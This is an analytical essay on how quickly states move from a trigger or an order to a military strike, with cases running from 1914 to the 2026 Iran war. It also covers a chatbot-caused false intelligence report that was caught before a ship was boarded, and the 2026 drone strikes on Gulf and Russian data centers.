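In a briefing transcribed by Iran Watch, General Caine said that US Central Command received the go order for the February 2026 attack at 3:38 p.m. on February 27 and that the attack began at 1:15 a.m. the next day. The interval was 9 hours 37 minutes.

In those hours, crews still had to load the last weapons and review their strike plans once more, while air-defense batteries checked their systems and two carrier groups moved toward their launch points. The military may not have needed all of that time. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account republished by The Irish Times, reports that Caine had told Trump he could wait until 4 p.m. and that the order arrived 22 minutes before that deadline. An order at 4 p.m. would have left 9 hours 15 minutes, so the forces needed no more than that. They might have managed with less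 if the planners had not timed the attack to a meeting of Iran's leaders on Saturday morning.

Trump posted his first threat, which counts here as the trigger, at 2:58 a.m. on January 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump warns Iran that US is 'locked and loaded'* (2026). The attack came 56 days, 22 hours and 17 minutes later. Less than 1 percent of that time fell between the go order and the attack.

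January 2 is not the only reasonable starting point, though.

| Event | Days before the attack |
|---|---|
| Netanyahu discusses new strikes with Trump in Florida, late December | About 60 |
| Trump first threatens Iran, January 2 | 57 |
| Trump holds back from an attack and orders the build-up, January 14 | 45 |
| Netanyahu presents a joint operation at the White House, February 11 | 17 |
| Trump holds the final meeting with his advisers, February 26 | 2 |

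The first threat was about Iran's treatment of protesters, while the attack targeted its leaders, missiles and navy. One could therefore argue that the January crisis concerned a different strike that never took place. According to Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026), the December conversation was about a follow-up to the 2025 strikes, mostly against missiles, with a tentative date around May. The attack came about two months earlier than that.

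Trump ordered the Maduro raid at 10:46 p.m. on January 2, and helicopters reached the compound 2 hours 15 minutes later, at 1:01 a.m. Caine gave both clock times in Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). The first weapons landed somewhat earlier, because American aircraft attacked Venezuelan air defenses as the helicopters approached. Launching the aircraft and flying to Caracas probably took up nearly all of those 2 hours 15 minutes.

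The raid had no obvious trigger. American prosecutors indicted Maduro in 2020. In August 2025 the US government raised the reward for information leading to his arrest to $50 million, and a CIA team began tracking him. About a week before the raid, Trump told him by phone that he had to surrender, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*. The time from trigger to strike was more than five years, about five months or about a week, depending on which event counts as the trigger.

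### Which approval counts as the go order

Leaders often approve a strike in stages. In June 2025, Trump told the military to begin its mission at about 5 p.m. on Friday, June 20, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025). The B-2 bombers took off at midnight, and the first bombs fell on Fordow at 6:40 p.m. on Saturday, Caine said in a briefing posted on Iran Watch. A later Pentagon account gives 6:45. By Caine's times, the bombers took off about 7 hours after the order and dropped the first bombs 18 hours 40 minutes later, for a total of about 25 hours 40 minutes.

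But Trump could still call the bombers back. He gave the final go-ahead on Saturday afternoon, as they were about to enter full radio silence, according to Axios. A White House official called this the "final order" in an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2025). If that is the go order, the interval was only a few hours, and most of the flight took place before the order. An attacker can send bombers before giving the final order because they can turn around, as long as the enemy doesn't notice them.

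The time from order to strike is just as ambiguous for Israel's attack in the same month. Israeli ministers approved the attack by a show of hands on the night of June 12. The military chief, Eyal Zamir, said that senior commanders then hurried from Jerusalem to their headquarters, and that pilots were already in the air when they entered the bunker. Israel National News reported that the first strikes landed at 2:55 a.m. This was hours after the vote, but four days after Netanyahu and his advisers made what other accounts call the final decision. Netanyahu dates his authorization to November 2024, according to Telangana Today's *Operation Rising Lion*.

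Clinton approved the military's plan in principle on August 14, 1998, a week after the embassy bombings, according to a White House briefing published by The American Presidency Project. He made the final decision early on August 20, and the missiles struck that day. The strikes therefore came six days after the approval in principle and less than a day after the final decision.

The Libya case shows more clearly how much preparation remained when a president wanted to act. George Shultz, then secretary of state, recalls the timetable in a memoir (Shultz, in *US bombing of Libya*). On April 5, the day of the Berlin bombing, the national security adviser thought Reagan would want to act by the following Tuesday or Wednesday. Reagan had chosen the potential targets by the time he met his advisers on that Wednesday, April 9. Two carrier groups were already in the Mediterranean, but Admiral William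 Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he would need another five or six days to prepare, until the next Monday or Tuesday.

During the same days, diplomats asked Britain for permission to use American bombers based there and France for permission to fly over its territory. Britain agreed, but France's refusal made the flight longer. Reagan signed the order on April 12, and the attack began at 7 p.m. Washington time on April 14, "right on the nose", as he wrote in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1986). A White House spokesman said the specific go-ahead had come "very, very recently" (Los Angeles Times, 1986), so the time from order to strike may have been shorter than the two days in the table.

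### Delays that preparation did not remove

Officials who spoke to Axios disagreed about whether weather or coordination had postponed the attack on Iran planned for Saturday, February 21, 2026. A Trump administration official called talk of the moon or the weather "bull", then conceded there had been a weather issue, "more in the mind of the Israelis."

The target probably explains why the delay was exactly a week, which neither of the other explanations does. The opening strike was meant to kill Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at a meeting that he routinely held above ground on Saturdays. If the planners missed one Saturday, they had to wait seven days for the next, even if the skies cleared on Sunday. During that week intelligence officials grew more nervous that he would move to an underground bunker, but he did not, and the attack killed him.

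Accounts of the new date also differ. The Irish Times reports that new intelligence about the meeting, received in the last days of February, sped up the attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that the two governments had set the date well in advance. Both could be right if the attack was already planned for Saturday and the new intelligence confirmed where Khamenei would be.

The Maduro raid depended on the weather too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as a "trigger based mission", in which the conditions had to be right and officials checked them night after night. Trump said the raid nearly took place four days earlier, but the weather prevented it. Caine said the weather "broke just enough" on January 2. By then, the troops, who could reach the compound in 2 hours 15 minutes, had waited about a month.

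Finding a person at the right moment can take longer than preparing the strike. Planners chose August 20, 1998, partly because they expected bin Laden's network to gather that day at a camp near Khost, Afghanistan. The missiles missed him by a few hours, according to a Clinton administration official's testimony carried by CNN (2004). The administration kept looking for intelligence good enough to justify another attempt but never launched one. Being able to strike within hours was of little use when nobody knew where he would be. Attackers mostly avoid this problem when the target is a building.

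Leaders may also postpone a strike. Israel first scheduled its attack on Iran for April 2025. It nearly attacked that month and again in May, but postponed both times for undisclosed reasons, according to Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025). Legal approval can also add time, though the US administration informed Congress of the June 2025 strikes and the Maduro raid only afterwards.

### Does preparation explain the speed?

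In the table, strikes with more preparation did not generally come sooner after their triggers. The February 2026 attack drew on years of planning and came 57 days after the first threat, while the Entebbe rescue came six days after its trigger with almost no preparation for that particular target.

On June 27, 1976, hijackers seized an Air France airliner carrying many Israelis and took it to Entebbe airport in Uganda. They released most of the non-Israeli passengers and threatened to kill the rest. The Israeli government agreed to negotiate, and the hijackers extended their deadline to July 4. Late on July 3, Israeli commandos landed at the airport in transport planes, killed the hijackers and freed about 100 hostages. Three hostages and the commander of the assault team died in the raid.

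The Israelis improvised the plan within a week, but their general readiness partly made up for not having a specific plan in advance. They already had a trained commando unit and aircraft that could fly the 2,500 miles to Uganda. An Israeli company had helped build the airport, and the released passengers could describe the hijackers and the building. The soldiers also had time for a short rehearsal.

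The target also made the Entebbe raid easier, because transport planes could land on a runway close to the hostages. The force sent to Tehran in 1980 had no such runway, and its mission failed after more than five months of preparation. A commando raid on an airport is a poor guide to an attack on a buried nuclear plant such as Fordow, because a bomb able to reach the plant could not have been improvised in a week.

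Motivation can also shorten the time before a strike. According to The Washington Times (2004), on September 10, 2001, the Bush administration had just settled on a strategy of making one last diplomatic effort before trying to overthrow the Taliban, Afghanistan's rulers. The strategy was expected to take three years. American bombing began 27 days later. After the attacks of September 11, officials were willing to accept sacrifices and risks that they would have rejected the day before.

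Syria in 2017 was the quickest case. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), disturbing images of a chemical attack moved Trump to order missile strikes. The strikes came within three days. American destroyers were already close enough to fire, but they would have fired a month later if Trump had spent a month arguing with his advisers.

Leaders can also save time by accepting weaker evidence. On August 11, 1998, the intelligence director on Clinton's National Security Council staff warned that "we will need much better intelligence" on the Sudanese factory before seriously considering any options. Nine days later, Clinton's advisers judged the evidence good enough, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 6*. The staff had been warning about the factory before the embassy bombings, so they had already done some of the target work. Critics still accused the administration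 of acting too hastily.

The order-to-strike intervals are weak evidence that preparation speeds up strikes. Every known interval is under three days, but the interval is short whenever the order comes after preparation has finished, as in the earlier example of a leader who deliberates for 70 days. The table has no confirmed interval for the two least prepared operations, Entebbe and Afghanistan in 2001, so they can't be compared with the better-prepared ones.

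Cases in which a leader wanted to act but had to wait are more useful. Reagan waited five or six days in 1986. In 2026 Trump waited 45 days for the build-up, though he also had political reasons to hold back.

The wait before the June 2025 strike was shorter. By June 15, two days after Israel's attack, American officers were refining plans for Fordow drawn up years before. The plan was largely in place by June 19. Caine said the operation had gone from strategic planning to execution in "a matter of weeks". Hegseth spoke of "months and weeks" of preparation, and the Pentagon later stressed the 15 years of work on Fordow. These figures are compatible if they cover different parts of the job. The officers could finish in days because the target file and the bomb already existed.

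### The plans that never became strikes

Any list of strikes leaves out the plans that nobody carried out. In 1962 Kennedy had plans to attack Cuba but never used them. In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied attacks on China's nuclear sites. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared to bomb the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, but former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang for talks that helped lead to a deal.

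These omissions make crises with ready plans seem to lead to strikes faster than they do. The table gives a trigger-to-strike interval for eight operations: 3, 6, 9, 10, 13, 26, 57 and about 180 days. The median is 11.5 days. Cuba, China and Yongbyon have no interval because no strike took place, but they can be ranked as longer than all the others. Including them raises the median to 26 days.

Two more cases, neither of which ended in a strike, raise the median to 57 days across 13 cases. In December 1999 Clinton's counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, suggested attacking an al Qaeda training camp in the last week of the year. Berger wrote "no" in the margin, according to The Washington Times (2004). In 2019 Trump ordered air strikes on Iranian targets and then called them off at the last minute. The exact median means little, because these cases are hand-picked and governments keep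 most of their unused plans secret. But a complete list would probably raise it further.

Omitting plans that were never carried out matters less when measuring the time between an order and a strike. Kennedy never ordered the invasion of Cuba, so that case provides no evidence of how quickly the troops would have landed. Researchers can estimate how fast a military can act from the operations that leaders ordered, but to estimate how soon a crisis might lead to an attack, they also have to include the crises that ended without one.

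A second problem is that leaders prepare most when they are already inclined to attack. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli intelligence and the air force had found hundreds of possible targets in Iran by mid-2023, but these plans were not tied to a real date. Israel began its target bank only in late 2024, around the time Netanyahu authorized the operation. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that by December Israel's leaders were debating only when to strike. In 2026 several advisers believed that Trump had effectively decided weeks before the attack, and the talks with Iran gave the military more time to move forces. In both cases the wish to attack produced much of the preparation. If a determined leader prepares thoroughly and decides quickly, some of the speed comes from the determination rather than the preparation.

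Fordow is the best evidence that preparation does not always result from a leader's wish to strike. The study of the plant began under President Obama, who later chose a nuclear agreement instead of an attack, and continued under presidents who did not use the plan. Trump's wish to strike in June 2025 cannot have caused this work, done years earlier, which allowed the military to be ready within about a week.

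JNS reported that Zamir called Israel's preparation for February 2026 "short but intensive", which also fits this explanation. Israel had fought Iran eight months earlier, so its planners could reuse much of what they had learned, regardless of what its leaders wanted in the new crisis.

The effect of preparation is hard to separate from the effects of wealth and experience. The United States or Israel carried out each of the ten operations, and both have modern air forces, large intelligence services and crews with recent combat experience. Those advantages make it easier to write a good plan and to act quickly without one. A government with an equally detailed plan but few tankers or long-range aircraft might take much longer, but these cases can't show how much longer.

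## How a ready plan affects the decision to strike

Leaders who already want to attack tend to prepare for it, but having a finished plan may also make a leader more willing to attack.

Suppose a president must choose between bombing a nuclear plant and continuing to negotiate. If the military has already paid for the target file, the bomb and the training, the remaining cost of an attack looks small. The attack may also look more likely to succeed than the talks, because crews can rehearse it and report the results, which negotiators can't do. Ships and troops can't stay near the target indefinitely, so the president must eventually use them or send them home. The planners also made many choices before the crisis began, and a president who asks for something different may hear that it would take weeks.

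### The mobilization plans of 1914

Historians have long argued over whether plans like these caused the First World War. In 1914 the European powers mobilized by calling up reservists and sending them to the frontiers by rail, on schedules that staffs had spent years drawing up. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France quickly by way of Belgium and then move troops east against Russia, which would take longer to mobilize. Each day of Russian mobilization therefore left Germany less time to defeat France. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30 in support of Serbia, which Austria-Hungary had attacked, and by August 4 German troops were in Belgium.

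The plans were also hard to scale down or redirect. Russian leaders considered mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary, but their generals warned that a partial call-up would disrupt a full one. On August 1 Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly and wrongly believed that France might stay out of the war, wanted to send the whole army east. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, objected that nobody could improvise a new deployment for a million men.

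The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable". *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) argues more generally that rigid military routines can contribute to war. A government that can't adjust its plan may have to choose between carrying it out in full and doing nothing. Optimism made the plans more tempting. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, a "brief storm" in the German chancellor's words.

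Other historians reply that leaders chose the war. Herwig writes that a group of perhaps five to ten people made the decision in each country, and that no government even mentioned an unstoppable timetable when it decided (*The Marne, 1914*). Hamilton, in *War Planning*, objects to the idea of a fixed plan, because staffs kept revising their plans and sometimes improvised major changes at the last minute. Italy had promised to send an army to the Rhine to support Germany but declared neutrality instead. Austria-Hungary broke off its invasion of Serbia after frantic appeals from the German chief of staff and moved its armies to face Russia.

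Germany had also gone years without using its plan. At a "war council" in December 1912, the chief of staff wanted war "the sooner the better", according to an admiral's diary quoted in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), but the leaders put it off. They went ahead in 1914, so something besides the plan must explain the date, possibly a preventive motive. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum introduced by Robert Jervis, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. Marc Trachtenberg puts more weight on German reactions to Russian moves, but he also doubts that the military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy. He notes how little thought the continental governments gave to the terms of a settlement.

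The critics are probably right that the timetables did not determine whether the powers fought, but the plans did influence how the war began and spread. By Hamilton's count, five of the six major European powers started the war broadly as they had planned. Under Germany's plan, a quarrel in the Balkans led to an invasion of Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war. The Kaiser had already signed the mobilization order when Moltke objected, so their dispute was about where to send the army. The plan may also have made German leaders more impatient, because it relied on Russia mobilizing slowly and would have stopped working as Russia improved its railways.

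### The build-up against Iran in 2026

After the attack on Iran in February 2026, a US official told Axios that the talks had failed and added, "And we had our assets ready to go. So the president decided to strike." Taken literally, this means that readiness was part of the reason for the strike. The official may only have meant that the military was able to strike once the talks had failed.

The United States faced several pressures to attack. RANE had warned that the country could not sustain the build-up indefinitely, and thought Trump would need a deal strong enough to justify such a visible force without appearing to retreat. Every additional ship therefore made a modest deal harder to accept. The forces were also within Iran's reach. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told congressional leaders that Iran would hit American bases whether Israel or the United States struck first, so the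 two should act together. *All the President's men*, by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports that some Democrats found this circular, because the build-up could prompt the Iranian attack that Rubio cited as a reason to strike.

Earlier successes had made force look low-risk. Trump had ordered the killing of an Iranian general in 2020 and the bombing of nuclear sites in 2025 "without cost or consequence to him", former Middle East adviser Aaron David Miller says in *Trump told Iranian protesters help was on the way* (Madhani and Boak, 2026). Capturing Maduro in January added to his confidence. Mazzetti and colleagues report that General Caine warned him that every option against Iran would be much harder than that raid, but Trump told the public that Caine thought a war would be "something easily won".

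Being ready to strike Iran may have done more to make the attack larger than to cause it. In mid-January, before the build-up, the Pentagon could not have offered Trump a long campaign. By late January the military was offering him a wider range of options, including raids by American troops inside Iran. Before a meeting on February 18 he seemed to favor a small strike, followed by a larger one if Iran did not give up enrichment. Vice President JD Vance, who appeared to lean against attacking, argued that if the United States did attack it should "go big and go fast". More officials then came to support a joint campaign that would also target Iran's leaders.

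A competing interpretation is that Trump was already leaning toward war, and that this led to the build-up. The Irish Times reports that for many months his hawkish thinking had matched Netanyahu's more closely than some of his key advisers realized. Barbara Leaf, a former assistant secretary of state, pointed out that he sent a second carrier group during the talks. "You don't need that for more leverage in diplomacy," she told Mazzetti and colleagues.

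The administration does seem to have expected the build-up to give it leverage, though. On February 21 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff publicly wondered why Iran had not given in under so much naval power. Two days earlier, RANE had judged that the build-up was probably meant to win concessions, even though it thought an attack more likely than not. An Israeli intelligence official told Axios that Trump would have stopped the military track if Iran had given him what he wanted in Geneva. Ship movements can't show whether a government means to threaten or to attack, because it sends much the same ships for both. Trachtenberg makes a similar point about 1914, that governments often compromise only when war seems close, so they bargain and prepare to fight at the same time.

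Later events suggest that leaders can hold back forces that are ready to strike. On May 18, during a ceasefire, Trump announced that he was suspending attacks he said were due the next day, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). In early June, Israel was preparing to strike dozens of targets in Iran, in its biggest wave of strikes there since April. Trump warned Netanyahu that he might soon be on his own, and Netanyahu told his commanders to cancel the strikes, according to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026). Trump called off another campaign that summer. Readiness was probably necessary for the war that began in February and may have made it more tempting, but it did not make an attack inevitable.

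### Readiness as a reason to wait

A leader who can still strike at the last moment has less reason to strike early. In the invented example from the first section, a state has 30 days before a strike would come too late. If the leader waits as long as possible, and each day there is a 2 percent chance that the reason for attacking disappears because talks succeed or the intelligence proves wrong, the chance of a strike is 0.98 raised to the number of days waited.

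| Order-to-strike interval | Days the leader can wait | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 66 days | None, because it is already too late | 0% |
| 21 days | 9 | 83% |
| 1 day | 29 | 56% |
| 1 day, but the forces must leave after 14 days | 14 | 75% |

Cutting the interval from 66 days to 21 makes a strike possible and raises its probability from zero to 83 percent. Cutting it further, to 1 day, lowers the probability to 56 percent, because the leader can wait 20 more days to see whether the problem goes away. If the forces can't stay for the whole period, much of that benefit disappears.

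A state that takes longer to prepare a strike is not necessarily more peaceful. If its leaders know that they need 66 days, they may give the order long before they are sure of the threat, and they may find it embarrassing to turn back when better evidence arrives. The model also leaves out leaders who want to attack regardless and would use a 1-day interval to strike the next day.

Once forces are in place, leaders can delay a strike by a few days with little difficulty, as they did before the February attack. According to Mazzetti and colleagues, the United States and Israel discussed striking on Wednesday, February 25. The White House moved the date to Thursday night to allow one more round of talks in Geneva, then to Friday, and finally to Saturday morning. In January, by contrast, a delay had meant waiting weeks for ships and interceptors.

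Whether readiness encourages an attack or patience depends largely on how hard it is to maintain. Target files, stored bombs and bombers at their home bases are fairly easy to maintain, and several presidents left the plan to strike Fordow unused. Leaders face pressure to decide early when carriers are far from home, aircraft are crowded onto bases within the enemy's range, or the plan will soon stop working. Waiting is most useful when leaders doubt their evidence or expect negotiations to achieve something, provided the rival can't finish or hide its work in the meantime. If a leader has already decided to attack, or has only one large strike option, preparation is likely to bring the attack forward.

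### Acting quickly on a false report

Extra time only helps if someone uses it to check the evidence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) revealed that the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Boarding a ship is a much smaller act than bombing a nuclear plant, but both can be attempts to stop a weapons program before it succeeds.

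Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that a special operations analyst questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, so readers had little reason to suspect it differed from other reports.

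Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, according to passages of the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

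One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". China might have responded to a boarding with a protest rather than war, but armed Americans would still have boarded a Chinese ship because of an error that officials could have caught by rereading the underlying intelligence before the report went out.

American forces were already in the region for the war, so they did not need a long deployment that would have given analysts more time to check reports. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each day that someone notices a report is false. A military that acts after one day will catch 10 percent of its false reports, and one that needs nine days will catch 61 percent. A fast military can make up for this by requiring a person to review the original evidence before any aircraft takes off, though this slows it down somewhat.

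The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Schuler reports that its organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident and the strike on the school in Minab. The senators also wanted to know whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed.

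More checking would require more trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Maven project, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, The Decoder reports. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

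## What the 2026 attacks on data centers showed

In 2026 Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centers with drones, though apparently neither was trying to stop an AI breakthrough. The attacks showed how long the owners took to recover and which losses were permanent.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organizations. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at several Gulf states that hosted American forces.

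AWS said drones "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and another landed near the site in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. The company described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Customers had trouble with computing, storage, databases and the console they use to manage them, according to The National (2026).

AWS warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged," Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that one can fail without the others. Markovic (2026) writes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

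On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS said in a statement quoted in Haranas' *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that most customers had by then restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS is replacing equipment in the Emirates and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

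Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The strikes were therefore retaliation, and perhaps also an attempt to weaken the American war effort.

### Yandex and Sberbank in Russia

Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces.

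Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine and taxi, delivery, payment and cloud services. Drones hit one of its data centers on the night of October 7–8, a second on October 9 and a third on the night of October 10–11. The first and third shut down completely, and the second lost part of its infrastructure. The two that shut down reportedly housed all three of the supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models.

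After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites, but the monitoring group NetBlocks found that the network's connectivity still fell to about 70 percent of normal, as Antoniuk reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). By the third strike, Yandex was advising cloud customers not to rely only on switching between its own facilities, and it had arranged for competitors to take on some of those customers. Users across Russia had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments. More than a dozen outside services also had problems, including retailers, internet providers and an online psychotherapy service.

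On October 14 drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. The regional governor said the attack on the city also damaged several residential buildings and killed one person, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. By October 23 drones had also hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

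It is uncertain whether Ukraine was aiming at Russian AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters, "We always respond in kind," referring to the Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the strikes in a longer campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, while a Reuters report published by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, describes them as appearing to target Russia's AI ambitions.

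The Sberbank strike fits Reuters' interpretation best. Destroying an unfinished building interrupts few services, but the site was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027, so the attack resembles prevention. However, an expensive construction project is also an obvious target for a government that wants to hurt the Russian economy, and the only reason Ukraine has given is retaliation.

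### Lost service, data, chips and AI progress

The attacks caused four kinds of loss, which did not go together.

| | Amazon | Yandex | Sberbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Regional services still disrupted in September, most customers running elsewhere | Widespread outages, key functions back in three weeks | No interruption, according to the bank |
| Data | Lost if held only in Bahrain or one Emirati zone | 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data | No loss reported |
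| Chips | No count published | Supercomputers unharmed, according to the company, but other equipment destroyed | Unknown |
| AI progress | No delay reported | At least 15 to 18 days of supercomputer time | Possible delay to a supercomputer due in 2027 |

Yandex's services recovered much faster than its buildings. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the company had restored the key functions of all its services, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Experts had expected repairs to the buildings to take months or years, Euronews reported. Replacement equipment alone could take up to half a year to arrive, according to Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. A company can restore a service before repairs are finished by running it from another building.

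In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data but could not restore the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By December 2 the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its consumer storage service, Vedomosti reported. At both Amazon and Yandex, the data that was permanently lost had no usable copy elsewhere.

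In mid-October, outside observers expected Yandex to lose chips as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted on October 16 that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI, because Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model that Western sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a commercial interest in reassuring people, but only it could look inside the sites. Outsiders could learn as little about the machines from photographs of smoke over the sites as they could about Fordow's centrifuges from satellite images.

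Yandex still lost computing time. The supercomputers were offline on October 26. If they stopped when their buildings shut down, two had been idle for at least 18 days and the third for at least 15. Yandex said it would resume training language models on them once they were running. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations puts the gap at three to five years. Losing a few weeks would change little on either estimate, and the Council expected minimal effect on the global AI race.

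The four losses need to be counted separately, as a hypothetical case shows. An attack destroys a developer's data center on day 60 of a 90-day training run, the day after the developer saved a copy of the unfinished model elsewhere.

| What the developer still has | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|
| The copy, and access to equivalent chips within 14 days | 1 + 14 = 15 days |
| No copy, but access to equivalent chips within 14 days | 60 + 14 = 74 days |
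| The copy, but a 180-day wait for chips | 1 + 180 = 181 days |

The building is destroyed in all three cases, but the longest delay is 12 times the shortest. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI would need to know about the rival's backups and spare computing power, which it can't learn from overhead photographs. None of the 2026 attacks provides a measured delay of this kind, because neither Amazon nor Yandex is known to have lost a model it was training.

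### How much the attackers had prepared

Iran hit the Amazon sites one day after the American and Israeli attack. That is faster than any response in the earlier comparison of ten operations, which suggests that Iran had chosen at least some targets in the Gulf in advance. It had years to do so, since Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022. But a military with drones ready to launch can add a large, well-known building to its target list in hours, so the short interval does not prove that Iran had long planned to strike Amazon.

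The evidence of target work is somewhat better for a site that Iran has only threatened. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the location of Stargate UAE, a large AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran had found the site, which is only the first step in target development.

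Ukraine first struck Yandex 15 days after the Russian attack of September 23. Data centers had never been part of its air campaign, but it had the forces and the experience. Over the previous two years it had gone from sending single drones into Russia to launching salvos of drones and cruise missiles, and in April and May 2026 it brought important oil refineries to a halt, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Like the Israelis who improvised the Entebbe rescue, the Ukrainians could use general readiness against a new kind of target. It is unclear when their planners began studying Yandex, so the 15 days may include time spent studying the target, deliberating or both.

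Neither attacker appears to have needed a purpose-built weapon, because the buildings were above ground and militaries had been attacking other infrastructure with drones for years.

### Differences from a preventive strike

Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centers, so their forces were in action and their leaders did not have to decide whether a strike was worth starting a war. A government considering a preventive strike in peacetime would have to make that decision first, which might take weeks.

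Being at war also let the attackers try again. Ukraine struck four data centers in a week, so unlike an attacker that relies on surprise, it did not need any one raid to succeed. But the owner also had time to react, and Yandex relocated three supercomputers within 18 days of the first strike. The buildings are big and immobile, as the Council on Foreign Relations says of data centers, but the chips inside can be moved, so a target file that lists a building for its chips can go out of date in less than three weeks.

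The targets were also far from the frontier of AI. Yandex's best supercomputer ranked 101st in the world, and the three damaged sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. The campus planned in the Emirates would have 5 gigawatts, about 43 times as much. A frontier developer might have better defenses and more spare computing power, or it might depend so heavily on one huge site that it could not move the work. We can't tell from the 2026 attacks which is more likely.

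The attackers succeeded largely by causing disruption, which a preventive attacker might want to avoid. Interrupting payments and taxis served Ukraine's purpose of responding in kind. A state trying to stop one training run would regard the same outages as harm to civilians and a reason for its rival to retaliate. People who propose strikes on Chinese data centers can't cite the Yandex attack as a success, because according to the company, the attack disrupted its AI hardware least.

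### Defenses since the attacks

Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Egypt Independent that data center protection had focused on cyberattacks rather than drones or missiles.

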